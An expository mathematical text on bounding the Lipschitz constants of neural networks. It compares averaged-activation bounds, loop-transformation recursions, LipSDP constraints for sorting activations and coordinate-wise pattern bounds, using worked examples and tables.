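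Only the identity and the leaky ReLU have constants below ½. Song and Wang prove that a map with a constant below ½ must be one-to-one and must reach every output. The ReLU sends all negative numbers to zero and tanh never reaches 1, so neither can have a constant below ½. They also show that a proximity operator has a constant below ½ exactly when its φ has a Lipschitz gradient. For the leaky ReLU with slope a on negative inputs, φ(y) is (1/a − 1)y²/2 for negative y and zero for positive y. As a shrinks, this function approaches the φ of the ReLU, which is infinite for negative y. The gain is small in practice, since a = 0.01 gives a constant of 0.495 and a = 0.2 gives 0.4.

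Two activations in a row, with no weight matrix between them, need a separate calculation. Combettes and Yamada show that the composition of an α₁-averaged and an α₂-averaged map is averaged with constant at most

(α₁ + α₂ − 2α₁α₂)/(1 − α₁α₂),

which is ⅔ for two firmly nonexpansive maps. A ReLU layer followed by the block-mean projection, for example, has a constant of at most ⅔. Two increasing functions applied to the same coordinate do better, because the product of two slopes between 0 and 1 is again between 0 and 1, so the constant stays at ½ or below.

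### What rescaling costs

Swish and the GELU, a similar function common in language models, have slopes above 1 at some inputs, so they are not nonexpansive and the definition doesn't apply directly. Dividing the activation by its largest slope M and multiplying the next weight matrix by M fixes this without changing the network's output.

The GELU is tΦ(t), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ′ its density. Its slope is Φ(t) + tΦ′(t), which is highest at t = √2:

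M = Φ(√2) + √2·Φ′(√2) ≈ 0.921 + 0.208 = 1.129.

GELU's slopes at t and −t always add up to 1, so if M ≈ 1.129 is its largest slope, its lowest is 1 − M ≈ −0.129. Dividing GELU by M changes the lowest slope to about −0.114 and gives an averagedness constant of 1 − 1/(2M) ≈ 0.557. Swish has the same symmetry, with M ≈ 1.10.

The constant is therefore not much worse than the ReLU's, but each GELU also multiplies the bound by 1.129, so ten multiply it by 3.4 and twenty-four by 18. The GELU does stretch small changes by 1.129 around t = √2. A chain of ten GELUs with weights of 1 and suitable biases has a true Lipschitz constant of 3.4, so the factor is not an artefact of the method. The layers of a trained network may never reach their steepest points at the same input, in which case the factor is too pessimistic.

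Rescaling an activation function helps if its largest slope is below 1. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−t)) has slopes between 0 and ¼. We can multiply it by 4, which keeps its averagedness constant at ½, and divide the next weight matrix by 4. Rescaling each sigmoid layer this way reduces the bound by a factor of 4.

### Sorting activations

GroupSort, which Anil, Lucas and Grosse introduced in 2019, splits the units of a layer into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and sends (x₁, x₂) to (max, min). As long as the order of the inputs doesn't change, sorting is a fixed permutation, so it preserves length. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, designers of networks with Lipschitz constant 1 prefer GroupSort for this reason to the ReLU, which shrinks gradients during backpropagation. Plain ReLU networks with constrained norms cannot represent even the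 absolute value without losing gradient norm. However, ReLU networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1.

GroupSort permutes its inputs, and any permutation other than the identity has averagedness constant 1. GroupSort therefore has constant 1 too, and we can use only the fact that it is nonexpansive. MaxMin, which sorts pairs, is the two-dimensional counterpart of the absolute value. Averaging (x₁, x₂) with its sorted version gives the nearest point with x₁ ≥ x₂, just as averaging t with |t| gives the nearest non-negative number. GroupSort with larger groups is even further from a proximity operator, whose derivative matrices are symmetric. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) notes that the derivative matrix of GroupSort may not be symmetric, which happens when sorting moves three values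 round in a cycle.

If MaxMin replaces the ReLU in the diagonal network, inputs with 3x₁ < x₂ produce the output (x₂, 9x₁). The true Lipschitz constant rises from 3 to 9, which equals the layer product, so no tighter bound is possible.

Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window, has the same problem. Combettes and Pesquet write it as a sort of the window followed by a matrix that selects the last entry. The matrix can be part of the next layer's weights, but the sort still has averagedness constant 1. A mixture that gives weight ω to the sort and 1 − ω to the mean has constant at most (1 + ω)/2, so an equal mixture of max and average pooling has constant at most ¾.

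Max pooling is nonexpansive only if its windows do not overlap. *LipSSD* (2026), an object detector built from layers with known Lipschitz constants, keeps one max-pooling layer with 3 × 3 windows that move one pixel at a time. Each input can belong to nine windows, and if it is the largest value in all of them, a change to it appears nine times in the output. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore √9 = 3, which triples the detector's overall bound.

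### Other constraints for sorting

Sorting does have structure that a bound can use. LipSDP, a method that Fazlyab and co-authors published in 2019, bounds a network's Lipschitz constant by solving a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem whose constraint is that a matrix has no negative eigenvalue. It describes each activation by an inequality. For slopes between 0 and 1, as *LipKernel* (2024) sets out, the inequality is

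Σ λᵢ eᵢ(dᵢ − eᵢ) ≥ 0 for any positive weights λᵢ.

When the weights λᵢ are equal and positive, the condition Σᵢ λᵢeᵢ(dᵢ − eᵢ) ≥ 0, where d is the difference between two inputs and e is the difference between their outputs, is firm nonexpansiveness. Swapping two coordinates violates the condition whenever λ₂ > 0, since d = (1, 0) gives e = (0, 1) and the sum is −λ₂.

One workaround is to write MaxMin in terms of ReLUs, as max = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and min = x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁). *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) shows that LipSDP then gives MaxMin a bound of √2, although its Lipschitz constant is 1. The slope inequality does not account for the fact that one ReLU is on exactly when the other is off, so it allows an input change of (1, 0) to produce an output change of (1, 1).

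Their own constraint combines two facts about each group: sorting never increases the length of a change, and it preserves the sum of the entries exactly. For one group this becomes

dᵀTd ≥ eᵀTe, with T = λI + γ11ᵀ,

where 1 is the vector of ones, λ is non-negative and γ can have either sign. A similar constraint covers Householder activations, which reflect part of the input space across a plane that the network learns.

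The cancelling network has a Lipschitz bound of 0 when MaxMin replaces its ReLU. An input change t reaches the activation as (t, t). The activation's output change must have sum 2t and length at most √2|t|, so it must also be (t, t), which the last matrix (1, −1) sends to zero. The semidefinite program gives the same bound with λ = 2 and γ = −1, for which T equals W₂ᵀW₂ and W₁ᵀTW₁ is 0. This bound is exact because the network always outputs 1, whereas the layer product is still 2.

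Pauli and colleagues compared the bounds on MaxMin networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The lower bound in the table is the largest gradient norm over 200,000 random inputs.

| Layers, units per layer | Sampled lower bound | LipSDP, sorting constraints | LipSDP, MaxMin as ReLUs | Layer product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 16 | 20.98 | 22.59 | 23.92 | 23.46 |
| 5, 64 | 232.21 | 386.81 | 623.4 | 520.73 |
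| 8, 32 | 113.34 | 401.03 | 1,078.5 | 780 |
| 18, 128 | 536.04 | 24,271 | not reported | 74,167 |

For the three networks where the table lists both values, rewriting MaxMin as ReLUs gives bounds 2%, 20% and 38% higher than the layer product. In wider two-layer networks, the bound is slightly lower than the layer product. The sorting constraints improve on the layer product by only 4% in the smallest network, but a search over all possible orderings gives an upper bound of 22.02 there, which leaves little room for improvement. At 18 layers, their bound is a third of the layer product but still 45 times the sampled lower bound, which may be far below the true constant.

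## The averaged-activation bound for a whole network

For the identity part of an averaged activation, we can multiply the two neighbouring weight matrices and take the norm of the product, but for the nonexpansive part Q we have to multiply their norms. Combettes and Pesquet split every activation in a network this way and combine the resulting terms into a single averaged-activation bound θ. Their theorem does not require differentiable activations, so it covers ReLU, which is not differentiable at zero.

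### Two layers

Take the network x ↦ W_2 R(W_1x + b), where R is α-averaged, and let two inputs differ by d. The inputs of the activation then differ by W_1d, because the bias cancels, and its outputs differ by

(1−α)W_1d + αq, where ‖q‖ ≤ ‖W_1d‖.

Here q is the change in the output of Q. The matrix W_2 acts on both parts, and the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so the output of the network moves by at most

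(1−α)‖W_2W_1d‖ + α‖W_2q‖ ≤ ((1−α)‖W_2W_1‖ + α‖W_2‖ ‖W_1‖) ‖d‖.

For two layers, the factor in front of ‖d‖ is θ. With a ReLU, θ is the plain average of the joint norm and the layer product. Adding an activation after the last matrix would not change θ, since that activation never increases distances.

In the diagonal network, the joint norm is 3 and the layer product is 9, so θ = 6, twice the true constant of 3. In the cancelling network, the joint norm is 0 and the layer product is 2, so θ = 1, which equals the true constant.

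### Three layers

A third layer adds a second activation. Let y be the change that reaches it, so that

y = (1−α_1)W_2W_1d + α_1W_2q_1, where ‖q_1‖ ≤ ‖W_1d‖.

The second activation turns y into (1−α_2)y + α_2q_2 with ‖q_2‖ ≤ ‖y‖, and after W_3 the change is

(1−α_2)(1−α_1)W_3W_2W_1d + (1−α_2)α_1W_3W_2q_1 + α_2W_3q_2.

The map Q_2 need not be linear, so we cannot break q_2 into one contribution from each part of y. We only need its length, which is at most ‖y‖, and the two-layer result bounds ‖y‖. Substituting that bound leaves four products of norms. If both activations are ReLUs, each product has weight ¼:

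θ_3 = ¼(‖W_3W_2W_1‖ + ‖W_3W_2‖ ‖W_1‖ + ‖W_3‖ ‖W_2W_1‖ + ‖W_3‖ ‖W_2‖ ‖W_1‖).

Suppose the diagonal network gets a third layer W_3 = diag(3, 1), with a ReLU before it. The four products are:

| Places where we cut | Norms of the pieces | Product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 |
| After layer 1 | 3, 3 | 9 |
| After layer 2 | 3, 3 | 9 |
| After layers 1 and 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 27 |

Their average is 13.5. The network outputs 9 ReLU(x_1) and 3 ReLU(x_2), so its true constant is 9, and the layer product is 27.

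Pintore and Després give a shorter proof for activations that act on each coordinate separately, with slopes between 0 and 1. On each region the activation is then a diagonal matrix D with entries between 0 and 1, so D = ½(I + Z), where Z is diagonal with entries between −1 and 1. They substitute this into W_3D_2W_2D_1W_1, expand the product, and bound each term using ‖Z‖ ≤ 1. Since ‖Z‖ ≤ 1 also holds in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, θ is a valid bound in those norms too.

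### Any number of layers

Combettes and Pesquet prove the general case by induction on the number of layers. Suppose the bound holds for m−1 layers, and split the last activation between weight matrices, R_{m−1}. Its identity part joins W_m and W_{m−1} into a single matrix, which leaves a network with m−1 layers. Its Q part contributes ‖W_m‖ times the bound for the first m−1 layers. Hence

θ(W_m, …, W_1) = (1−α_{m−1}) θ(W_mW_{m−1}, W_{m−2}, …, W_1) + α_{m−1} ‖W_m‖ θ(W_{m−1}, …, W_1).

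Unrolling this all the way down doubles the number of terms at each activation, so a network with m layers has 2^(m−1) of them. Each term belongs to a set J of cuts, where a cut after layer i means that we multiply norms there instead of joining the matrices. Let σ_J be the product of the norms of the pieces. For four layers and a single cut after layer 2, for instance, σ_J is ‖W_4W_3‖ ‖W_2W_1‖. Then

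θ_m = Σ_J (product of α_i over i in J) · (product of 1−α_i over i not in J) · σ_J,

where the sum runs over all subsets J of {1, …, m−1}. If every activation is firmly nonexpansive, all the weights equal 1/2^(m−1), and θ is the plain average of the 2^(m−1) products.

If we cut the network after each layer i with probability α_i, independently of the other layers, the weight of J is the probability that the cuts fall exactly at the places in J. So θ is the expected product of the norms of the pieces. ReLUs have α = 1/2, so a network with eleven layers is cut into six pieces on average. The network is never cut after an identity activation (α = 0) and always cut after GroupSort or the sort inside max pooling (α = 1).

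### A recursion over the last cut

A network with twenty layers has 524,288 cut patterns, but only 210 runs of adjacent layers. We can avoid listing the patterns if we group them by their last cut. If the last cut falls after layer i, the layers beyond it form one piece with norm ‖W_m···W_{i+1}‖, and the layers up to i contribute their own expected product, θ_i. This gives

θ_m = Σ_{i=0}^{m−1} α_i θ_i (1−α_{i+1})···(1−α_{m−1}) ‖W_m···W_{i+1}‖, with α_0 = θ_0 = 1.

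The term i = 0 covers the pattern with no cuts. Computing θ_1, θ_2, … in turn uses each of the m(m+1)/2 norms once. On the diagonal network with the third layer, it runs as follows:

- θ_1 = ‖W_1‖ = 3
- θ_2 = ½θ_1‖W_2‖ + ½‖W_2W_1‖ = 4.5 + 1.5 = 6
- θ_3 = ½θ_2‖W_3‖ + ¼θ_1‖W_3W_2‖ + ¼‖W_3W_2W_1‖ = 9 + 2.25 + 2.25 = 13.5

If every activation is firmly nonexpansive, we can leave the factors of 1/2 out of the recursion and divide once at the end. Set S_0 = 1 and S_n = Σ_{i=1}^{n} S_{i−1}‖W_n···W_i‖. Then θ_m = S_m/2^(m−1), and the example gives S_1 = 3, S_2 = 12, S_3 = 54 and θ_3 = 54/4. *Stability Bounds for the Unfolded Forward-Backward Algorithm* (2024) uses the recursion in this form. The forward-backward algorithm alternates a gradient step with a proximity operator, so a fixed number of its iterations is a network whose activations are all firmly nonexpansive.

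Every coefficient in the recursion is non-negative, so θ still gives a guaranteed bound if we replace each norm with an upper bound. If we use power-method values for the norms, θ gives only an estimate.

The recursion is also convenient for certified radii, which need a bound on the difference between each pair of class scores. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that the pairs differ only in the last step. For classes j and k, we replace W_m by the difference of its rows j and k and keep θ_1, …, θ_{m−1} the same. Every product that starts with this difference is a single row, whose norm is its length. The 45 pairs in a ten-class classifier share all the computation up to layer m−1.

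### The same number from a loop transformation

Fazlyab and colleagues reached this recursion in another way and named their method LipLT. They start from the slopes of a coordinate-wise activation φ, which lie between s and M. Bounding φ by its largest slope alone would give the same result for all activations with slopes between −M and M, so it makes no use of the fact that the ReLU never decreases. To use it, they subtract from φ a straight line through the middle of its slope range,

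ψ(t) = φ(t) − ct, with c = (s + M)/2.

The slopes of ψ lie between −h and h, where h = (M − s)/2. Control engineers call the step that produces ψ a loop transformation. It subtracts a linear function from a nonlinear component and adds it back along a parallel path, which leaves the whole system unchanged.

For the ReLU, c and h are both ½ and ψ(t) = |t|/2, which is the same split as before. Let y_k be the signal just after weight matrix k, and leave out the biases. Unrolling three layers gives

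y_3 = W_3ψ(y_2) + ½W_3W_2ψ(y_1) + ¼W_3W_2W_1x.

Since ψ at most halves distances, a bound m_k for each y_k satisfies

m_3 = ½‖W_3‖m_2 + ¼‖W_3W_2‖m_1 + ¼‖W_3W_2W_1‖,

which is the recursion for θ_3. Fazlyab and colleagues prove by induction that m_k equals θ_k at every depth when the slopes lie between 0 and 1. They count the recursion among the advantages of their derivation, although Combettes and Pesquet had already stated an equivalent one.

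The two methods also agree for other slope ranges. If M = 1, then c = 1−α and h = α. For any other M, if α is the constant of the activation after rescaling its largest slope to 1, then c = M(1−α) and h = Mα. Each activation therefore contributes one factor of M to every term, just as rescaling does. The GELU has slopes between about −0.129 and 1.129, so c is 0.5 and h is 0.629. Both methods therefore give the diagonal network with a GELU the bound 0.5·3 + 0.629·9 ≈ 7.2.

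Subtracting a line of slope ½ from the ReLU is the best choice for two layers. If we subtract γt instead, the bound becomes

|γ| ‖W_2W_1‖ + max(|γ|, |1−γ|) ‖W_2‖ ‖W_1‖.

For the diagonal network, the expression equals 9 at γ = 0, 7.5 at γ = ¼, 6 at γ = ½ and 9 at γ = ¾. In general, it falls until γ = ½, or stays constant if the two norms are equal, and then rises.

*Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) allows a different line for each unit and works with the slopes that occur near a given input. Because finding the best lines can be a nonconvex problem, the paper instead subtracts half of each unit's largest slope, which provably improves on the layer product.

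LipLT also covers layers with skip connections, of the form h(x) = Hx + Gφ(Wx), which the theorem for a plain chain of layers does not. For slopes between 0 and 1 the bound for one such layer is

‖H + ½GW‖ + ½‖G‖ ‖W‖.

The function x − ReLU(x) on the real line has H = 1, G = −1 and W = 1. Adding the Lipschitz constants of its two terms gives a bound of 2, whereas LipLT gives ½ + ½ = 1, which is the true constant.

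Fazlyab and colleagues show that the recursion gives weaker bounds when it tracks the signal after each activation rather than after each weight matrix, because each term then separates a weight matrix from the layers before it. On the three-layer diagonal network, the bound for the signal after the second ReLU is 7.5, and multiplying by ‖W_3‖ gives 22.5, compared with 13.5 when the signal is tracked after each weight matrix. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) tracks the signal after each activation, in general p-norms, because its bound on the network's curvature requires a Lipschitz bound for every hidden layer.

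### How low and how high the bound can go

Joining matrices never increases a product of norms. Every σ_J therefore lies between ‖W_m···W_1‖, which has no cuts, and the layer product, which has all of them. The bound θ is a weighted average of the σ_J with weights that add up to 1, so

‖W_m···W_1‖ ≤ θ_m ≤ ‖W_m‖···‖W_1‖.

θ equals the norm of the whole product when every α_i is 0, because no cuts happen, and equals the layer product when every α_i is 1, because all the cuts happen.

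The bound also never falls as any α_i grows. With the cuts fixed everywhere except after layer i, the expected product is (1−α_i)σ_J + α_iσ_{J∪{i}}, which cannot fall as α_i grows because σ_{J∪{i}} is at least σ_J. Averaging over the other cuts preserves this. On the three-layer diagonal network θ is 9 + 18α_1α_2, which is 11.9 for a leaky ReLU with slope 0.2 on negative inputs (α = 0.4), 13.5 for a ReLU and 27 for the absolute value. Combettes and Pesquet conclude that, for stability, proximity operators are better activations than functions with α above ½. This conclusion is about the bound, since the true Lipschitz constant of this particular network is 9 with any of the three activations.

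For ReLU networks θ has a second lower limit. The term with every cut is the layer product with weight 1/2^(m−1), and the other terms are never negative, so

θ_m ≥ ‖W_m‖···‖W_1‖ / 2^(m−1).

Pintore and Després stress an advantage of this weight, that the influence of the layer product shrinks rapidly with depth. But θ can improve on the layer product by at most a factor of 2 per activation. For the ten-layer network that Scaman and Virmaux trained, θ is at least 37.6 if nine ReLU layers separate the weight matrices, more than twice the constant that their grid search found. AlexNet has eight weight layers, so the largest possible gain would be 2^7 = 128 if only ReLUs stood between them. Max pooling forces a cut at three of these seven places, which reduces the largest gain to 16. The bound for AlexNet is therefore at least 2.3 million, which is too large for a useful certified radius.

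Some networks reach this lower limit, and θ can be exact there. One of the building blocks that Pintore and Després use is the hat function

g(x) = 1 − ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2x),

which rises with slope 2 up to x = ½ and then falls with slope −2. Its first matrix is the column (2, −2) and its second the row (−1, −1). Applying g to its own output r times gives a sawtooth with slopes ±2^r. If we merge the matrices that have no activation between them, the network has r + 1 weight matrices and a layer product of 4^r. Every product of two or more adjacent matrices is zero, because (−1, −1) times (2, −2) is zero. Only the term with all the cuts remains, so θ = 4^r/2^r = 2^r, the true constant.

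Most networks fall between these cases. Suppose that each place where we join two layers reduces the product of norms by the same factor r, whatever happens elsewhere. Each activation then multiplies the expected product by α_i + (1−α_i)r, and for ReLUs

θ_m / (‖W_m‖···‖W_1‖) = ((1 + r)/2)^(m−1).

With r = ⅓, this gives 6 for the diagonal network, as before. With the third layer added, it gives 12 instead of 13.5 because it assumes equal gains. Under that assumption, joining all three matrices would reduce the layer product from 27 to 3, but the product falls only to 9 because W_3 stretches the same coordinate as W_1.

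Large square matrices with independent random entries gain more than the formula predicts as the pieces grow longer. Random-matrix theory puts the norm of a product of n such matrices at √((n+1)^(n+1)/n^n)/2^n of the product of their norms. Putting these values into the recursion, with ReLUs between the layers, gives the following fractions of the layer product:

| Layers | Norm of the whole product | θ | Lower limit 1/2^(m−1) |
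|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.16 | 0.002 |

With r = 0.65, the formula gives 0.18 at ten layers, close to the 0.16 in the table. Each further layer lowers the fraction by about a fifth, while the layer product usually grows by more than that.

### Where the slack comes from

The proof bounds each term separately, although the terms share the same input change and the same maps Q. In the diagonal network, the output change is ½W_2W_1d + ½W_2q. The length of W_2q reaches its maximum, 9, only if d = (1, 0) and Q turns W_1d = (3, 0) into q = (0, 3). Then W_2W_1d = (3, 0) is perpendicular to W_2q = (0, 9), and the output change has length 4.7. It could reach the bound of 6 only if the two vectors pointed the same way.

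We can calculate how much this loosens the bound. If we know only that the activation is firmly nonexpansive, the best possible bound for the diagonal network is 5. The activation that replaces both coordinates by their mean attains this bound. It makes the network linear, and the network's matrix, with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (4.5, 1.5), has norm 5.

No firmly nonexpansive activation gives this network a Lipschitz constant above 5. Let the input change be d = (cos t, sin t), so that v = W_1d has squared length 1 + 8cos²t. The activation's output change lies in the ball whose diameter runs from 0 to v. For a unit vector w = (cos p, sin p), let a = W_2w, which has squared length 1 + 8sin²p. The network's output then moves along w by at most ½(a·v + ‖a‖ ‖v‖). Here a·v is 3cos(p−t), and ‖a‖ ‖v‖ is at most the average of the two squared lengths, which is 5 + 4 sin(p+t) sin(p−t). The sum a·v + ‖a‖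 ‖v‖ is therefore at most 5 + 3cos(p−t) + 4|sin(p−t)|, which never exceeds 10, so the output moves along w by at most 5.

In this network, θ is 6 and the true Lipschitz constant is 3. Assuming only that the activation is averaged, which allows it to mix coordinates, accounts for the increase from 3 to 5. Bounding the terms separately accounts for the increase from 5 to 6.

Both effects grow with depth. If the maps Q_1 and Q_2 are linear, the three-layer output change is a quarter of

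W_3W_2W_1d + W_3W_2Q_1W_1d + W_3Q_2W_2W_1d + W_3Q_2W_2Q_1W_1d.

The maps Q_1 and Q_2 each appear in two of the four terms. In a network with ten layers, each Q_i appears in 256 of the 512 terms, and the bound takes the worst case over Q_i separately in each. In the diagonal network, the last of the four terms reaches norm 27 only if Q_1 moves the signal from the first coordinate to the second and Q_2 moves it back. With ReLU activations, Q_1 and Q_2 are diagonal matrices with entries between −1 and 1, so that term's norm is at most 9. Using 9 in place of 27 would lower the bound from 13.5 to 9, the true constant.

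If the activation mixes coordinates, θ can be close to the true Lipschitz constant. Combettes and Pesquet give a two-layer example in two dimensions whose activation reflects the signal, applies tanh to each coordinate and reflects the result back. All the weights are positive, and ‖W_2W_1‖ is 54.7. Near one input, a small change in the input moves the output 58.2 times as far, so the true constant is at least 58.2. The bound θ is 60.5, which is at most 4% too large, and the layer product is 66.3.

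### Tests on random and constructed networks

Combettes and Pesquet tested θ on networks with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 units and 3 outputs, with ReLU activations. They drew all the weights independently from a normal distribution, 1,000 times. The fractions of the layer product were:

| Quantity | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Norm of the whole product | 0.37 | 0.12 |

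The average θ matches the table's value for three large square matrices, although these matrices are small and not square. The four terms of θ_3 average 0.67. The term with all the cuts is 1 by definition and the term with none averages 0.37, so the other two terms, each with one pair of layers joined, must average 0.65. A single join therefore lowers a term from 1 to 0.65 on average. The smallest θ in the 1,000 draws was still about half the layer product, while the lower limit is a quarter.

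Pintore and Després repeated the experiment and obtained the same results for the Euclidean norm. When they measured distance by the largest coordinate instead, the ratio of θ to the layer product averaged 0.45 and ranged from 0.37 to 0.58. The smaller ratio does not mean θ is a better certificate in that norm, because the layer product also changes with the norm.

Their networks for approximating x² on the interval from 0 to 1 show the effect of greater depth. These networks add up the sawtooth functions above, with the one that has r teeth-doublings divided by 4^r, and one extra unit per layer carries the running sum. The slope of x² is at most 2 on this interval, and the network's true constant does not grow significantly with depth, yet θ grew exponentially with the number of layers. The lower limit explains this growth. Each middle weight matrix contains the sawtooth's 2 × 2 block, whose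 entries are all ±2 and whose norm is 4, so each extra layer multiplies the layer product by at least 4 and the product's contribution to θ by at least 2. The division by 4^r happens where the sawtooth enters the running sum, and a product of separate norms cannot reflect it.

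## Bounds for activations that act on each coordinate

The averaged-activation bound θ allows for activations that mix coordinates, but ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. Combettes and Pesquet use this fact to derive a second bound, which they write ϑ and we call K, following Pintore and Després.

### The bound K

Suppose that layer i applies an α_i-averaged function to each coordinate. The slope of such a function between any two points lies between 1−2α_i and 1. If the inputs of the activation differ by d, its outputs therefore differ by Λ_i d, where Λ_i is a diagonal matrix with one slope per coordinate. The slopes depend on the two inputs, but the range does not. Applying this from the first layer to the last gives, for a network with no activation at the end,

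T(x) − T(y) = W_m Λ_{m−1} W_{m−1} ··· Λ_1 W_1 (x − y).

This is an equation, so no slack has entered yet. A final activation could only shorten the difference. The coordinate-wise bound is the largest stretch that any such matrix can produce:

K = max ‖W_m Λ_{m−1} ··· Λ_1 W_1‖, over diagonal Λ_i whose entries are 1−2α_i or 1.

For the ReLU the entries are 0 or 1, so each choice of the Λ_i is an on-off pattern of the hidden units.

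The definition uses only the two ends of each slope range, although a slope between two points can lie anywhere in between. The ends suffice because we can move each slope to an end without lowering the norm. If we fix the other slopes, the whole matrix has the form A + sB, where s is the slope we are moving. By the triangle inequality, ‖A + sB‖ is a convex function of s, so it is largest at one end of the range. Moving each slope in turn leads to a matrix that K includes. The norm is not convex in all the slopes together, because slopes from different layers multiply each other, but the argument needs convexity in only one slope at a time.

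K is never larger than θ. Pintore and Després's proof of θ for coordinate-wise activations already shows this for slopes between 0 and 1, and writing Λ_i = (1−α_i)I + α_iΘ_i, where Θ_i is diagonal with entries 1 and −1, extends it to any α_i. The choice Λ_i = I shows that K is at least ‖W_m···W_1‖, so

‖W_m···W_1‖ ≤ K ≤ θ ≤ ‖W_m‖···‖W_1‖.

Raising an α_i widens the range of slopes, so K never falls when an α_i grows.

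In the diagonal network, W_2ΛW_1 is diag(3λ_1, 3λ_2) and K is 3. In the cancelling network, W_2ΛW_1 is the number λ_1 − λ_2 and K is 1. Both values of K equal the true constants. θ can improve on the layer product by at most a factor of 2 per ReLU layer, but K has no such limit. If we replace each 3 in the diagonal network by 100, the layer product is 10,000, θ is 5,050, and K is 100.

In Combettes and Pesquet's test on 1,000 random ReLU networks, K averaged 0.45 of the layer product, compared with 0.67 for θ. The smallest value of K was 0.24, while θ cannot fall below 0.25 with two ReLU layers. The paper labels both the 0.45 and the 0.24 with the symbol for θ, although it has already given the average of θ as 0.67.

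### What K costs and what it leaves out

A network with N hidden units has 2^N patterns. The random networks above have 16 hidden units, so a computer can check all 65,536 patterns one by one, but a network with 100 hidden units has about 10^30. Computing K is NP-hard, because K equals the true constant in the special case that Scaman and Virmaux used to prove NP-hardness, where every pattern occurs at some input. Some programs search the patterns more efficiently. For example, *LipBaB* (2021) refines an upper bound by branch and bound until it is exact. These programs still cannot handle large networks.

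K can also exceed the true constant, because it covers patterns that no input produces. Sbihi, Jan and Couellan (2024), in *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem*, give a small example:

x − 1 = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x).

The true constant is 1, but K is 2. Here W_1 is the column (1, −1) and W_2 is the row (1, −1), so W_2ΛW_1 = λ_1 + λ_2, which equals 2 when both units are on. No input turns both on, because the first is on only for x > 1 and the second only for x < 1.

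A small change of bias makes that pattern occur. If the second unit computes ReLU(1.1 − x), both units are on between 1 and 1.1, and the function has slope 2 there. In any ReLU network, we can make any pattern occur by choosing the biases one layer at a time, starting with the first, so that each unit's input has the required sign at x = 0. Near x = 0 the network is then an affine map with the matrix of that pattern. K is therefore the largest Lipschitz constant among all ReLU networks with the given weight matrices, and any certificate smaller than K has to use the biases.

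Sbihi and colleagues use them by searching only the patterns that some input produces. They require each unit's input to have the sign that the pattern specifies. If zero counts as either sign, the pattern with both units on is allowed only at x = 1, and the result is still 2. If zero is excluded, the result is 1. They show that both versions give the true constant for almost all choices of weights and biases.

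### Networks with nonnegative weights

In one case K needs no search. Each entry of W_m Λ_{m−1} ··· Λ_1 W_1 is a sum over paths from one input to one output. A path contributes the product of the weights along it, times the slopes of the units it passes through. If no weight is negative, every path contributes most when all its slopes are 1, since no slope is larger than 1 in size. Setting all slopes to 1 then gives the largest possible norm, and

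K = ‖W_m···W_1‖.

This is Combettes and Pesquet's theorem for positively weighted networks. They prove it under a weaker condition that allows some negative weights, namely that all paths ending in the same output have the same sign. The theorem also holds in other norms, provided the length of an input does not depend on the signs of its coordinates.

The diagonal network has nonnegative weights, so the theorem gives K = 3 regardless of α. With the absolute value as activation, for which α = 1, θ rises to the layer product of 9 but K stays at 3. The cancelling network fails the condition because one of its paths contributes 1 and the other −1.

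For ReLU networks with nonnegative weights, ‖W_m···W_1‖ is the exact Lipschitz constant whatever the biases. When every input coordinate is large and positive, every unit that depends on the input is active, so the network's Jacobian is W_m···W_1. Computing the constant therefore requires only one norm. The restriction is severe, however, because such networks can represent only convex functions that never decrease when an input grows.

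### An activation that mixes coordinates

The theorem fails if the activation mixes coordinates, even when all the weights are positive. Combettes and Pesquet built their two-layer example, in which tanh acts between two reflections, to show this. Its matrices are

W_1 = [1 3; 3 3], W_2 = [10 2; 7 4], U = ½[√3 1; 1 −√3],

where semicolons separate rows and U is the reflection. At the input (−3.4, 2), a small change in the direction (1, √3) comes out 58.18 times as long, so ‖W_2W_1‖, which is 54.72, is not a Lipschitz bound for this network.

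We can still apply K if we move the reflections into the weights. The network is the same function as one with matrices UW_1 and W_2U and an ordinary tanh layer between them. The first of these matrices is

UW_1 ≈ [2.37 4.10; −2.10 −1.10],

which has negative entries, so the theorem no longer applies. The four patterns can be checked by hand. With both slopes equal to 1 the norm is 54.72, as before. With slope 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second it is 59.54, which is K. The second unit partly cancels the first, and switching it off lets more of the change through, as in the cancelling network.

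Here K equals the true Lipschitz constant, 59.54. Because UW_1 is invertible, we can choose inputs that send 0 to the first tanh, where its slope is 1, and an arbitrarily large number to the second, where its slope is almost 0. The stretch at these inputs approaches 59.54 as the second number grows. The input that Combettes and Pesquet chose is already near this limit, since it sends about 0.15 to the first tanh and 4.9 to the second. The averaged-activation bound of 60.50 is therefore 1.6% above the true constant, and the layer product of 66.29 is 11% above it.

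### Replacing weights by their absolute values

For weights of mixed sign, the argument about paths still gives a bound that takes one norm to compute. Let |W| be the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The sum over paths is at most the sum of the absolute values of the paths, and this is an entry of |W_m|···|W_1|. Hence

K ≤ ‖ |W_m| ··· |W_1| ‖.

Combettes and Pesquet prove this for the Euclidean norm and many other norms. The absolute-value bound is 3 for the diagonal network and 2 for the cancelling network. The second value equals the layer product because taking absolute values turns the row (1, −1) into (1, 1), which removes the cancellation.

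Pintore and Després recover some of the cancellation by combining absolute values with the cuts behind θ. For each set of cuts, they multiply out the matrices within every piece first, and only then take absolute values. They multiply the resulting matrices together, take the norm, and average over all the sets of cuts. For two ReLU layers without a final activation the combined bound is

½‖ |W_2W_1| ‖ + ½‖ |W_2| |W_1| ‖.

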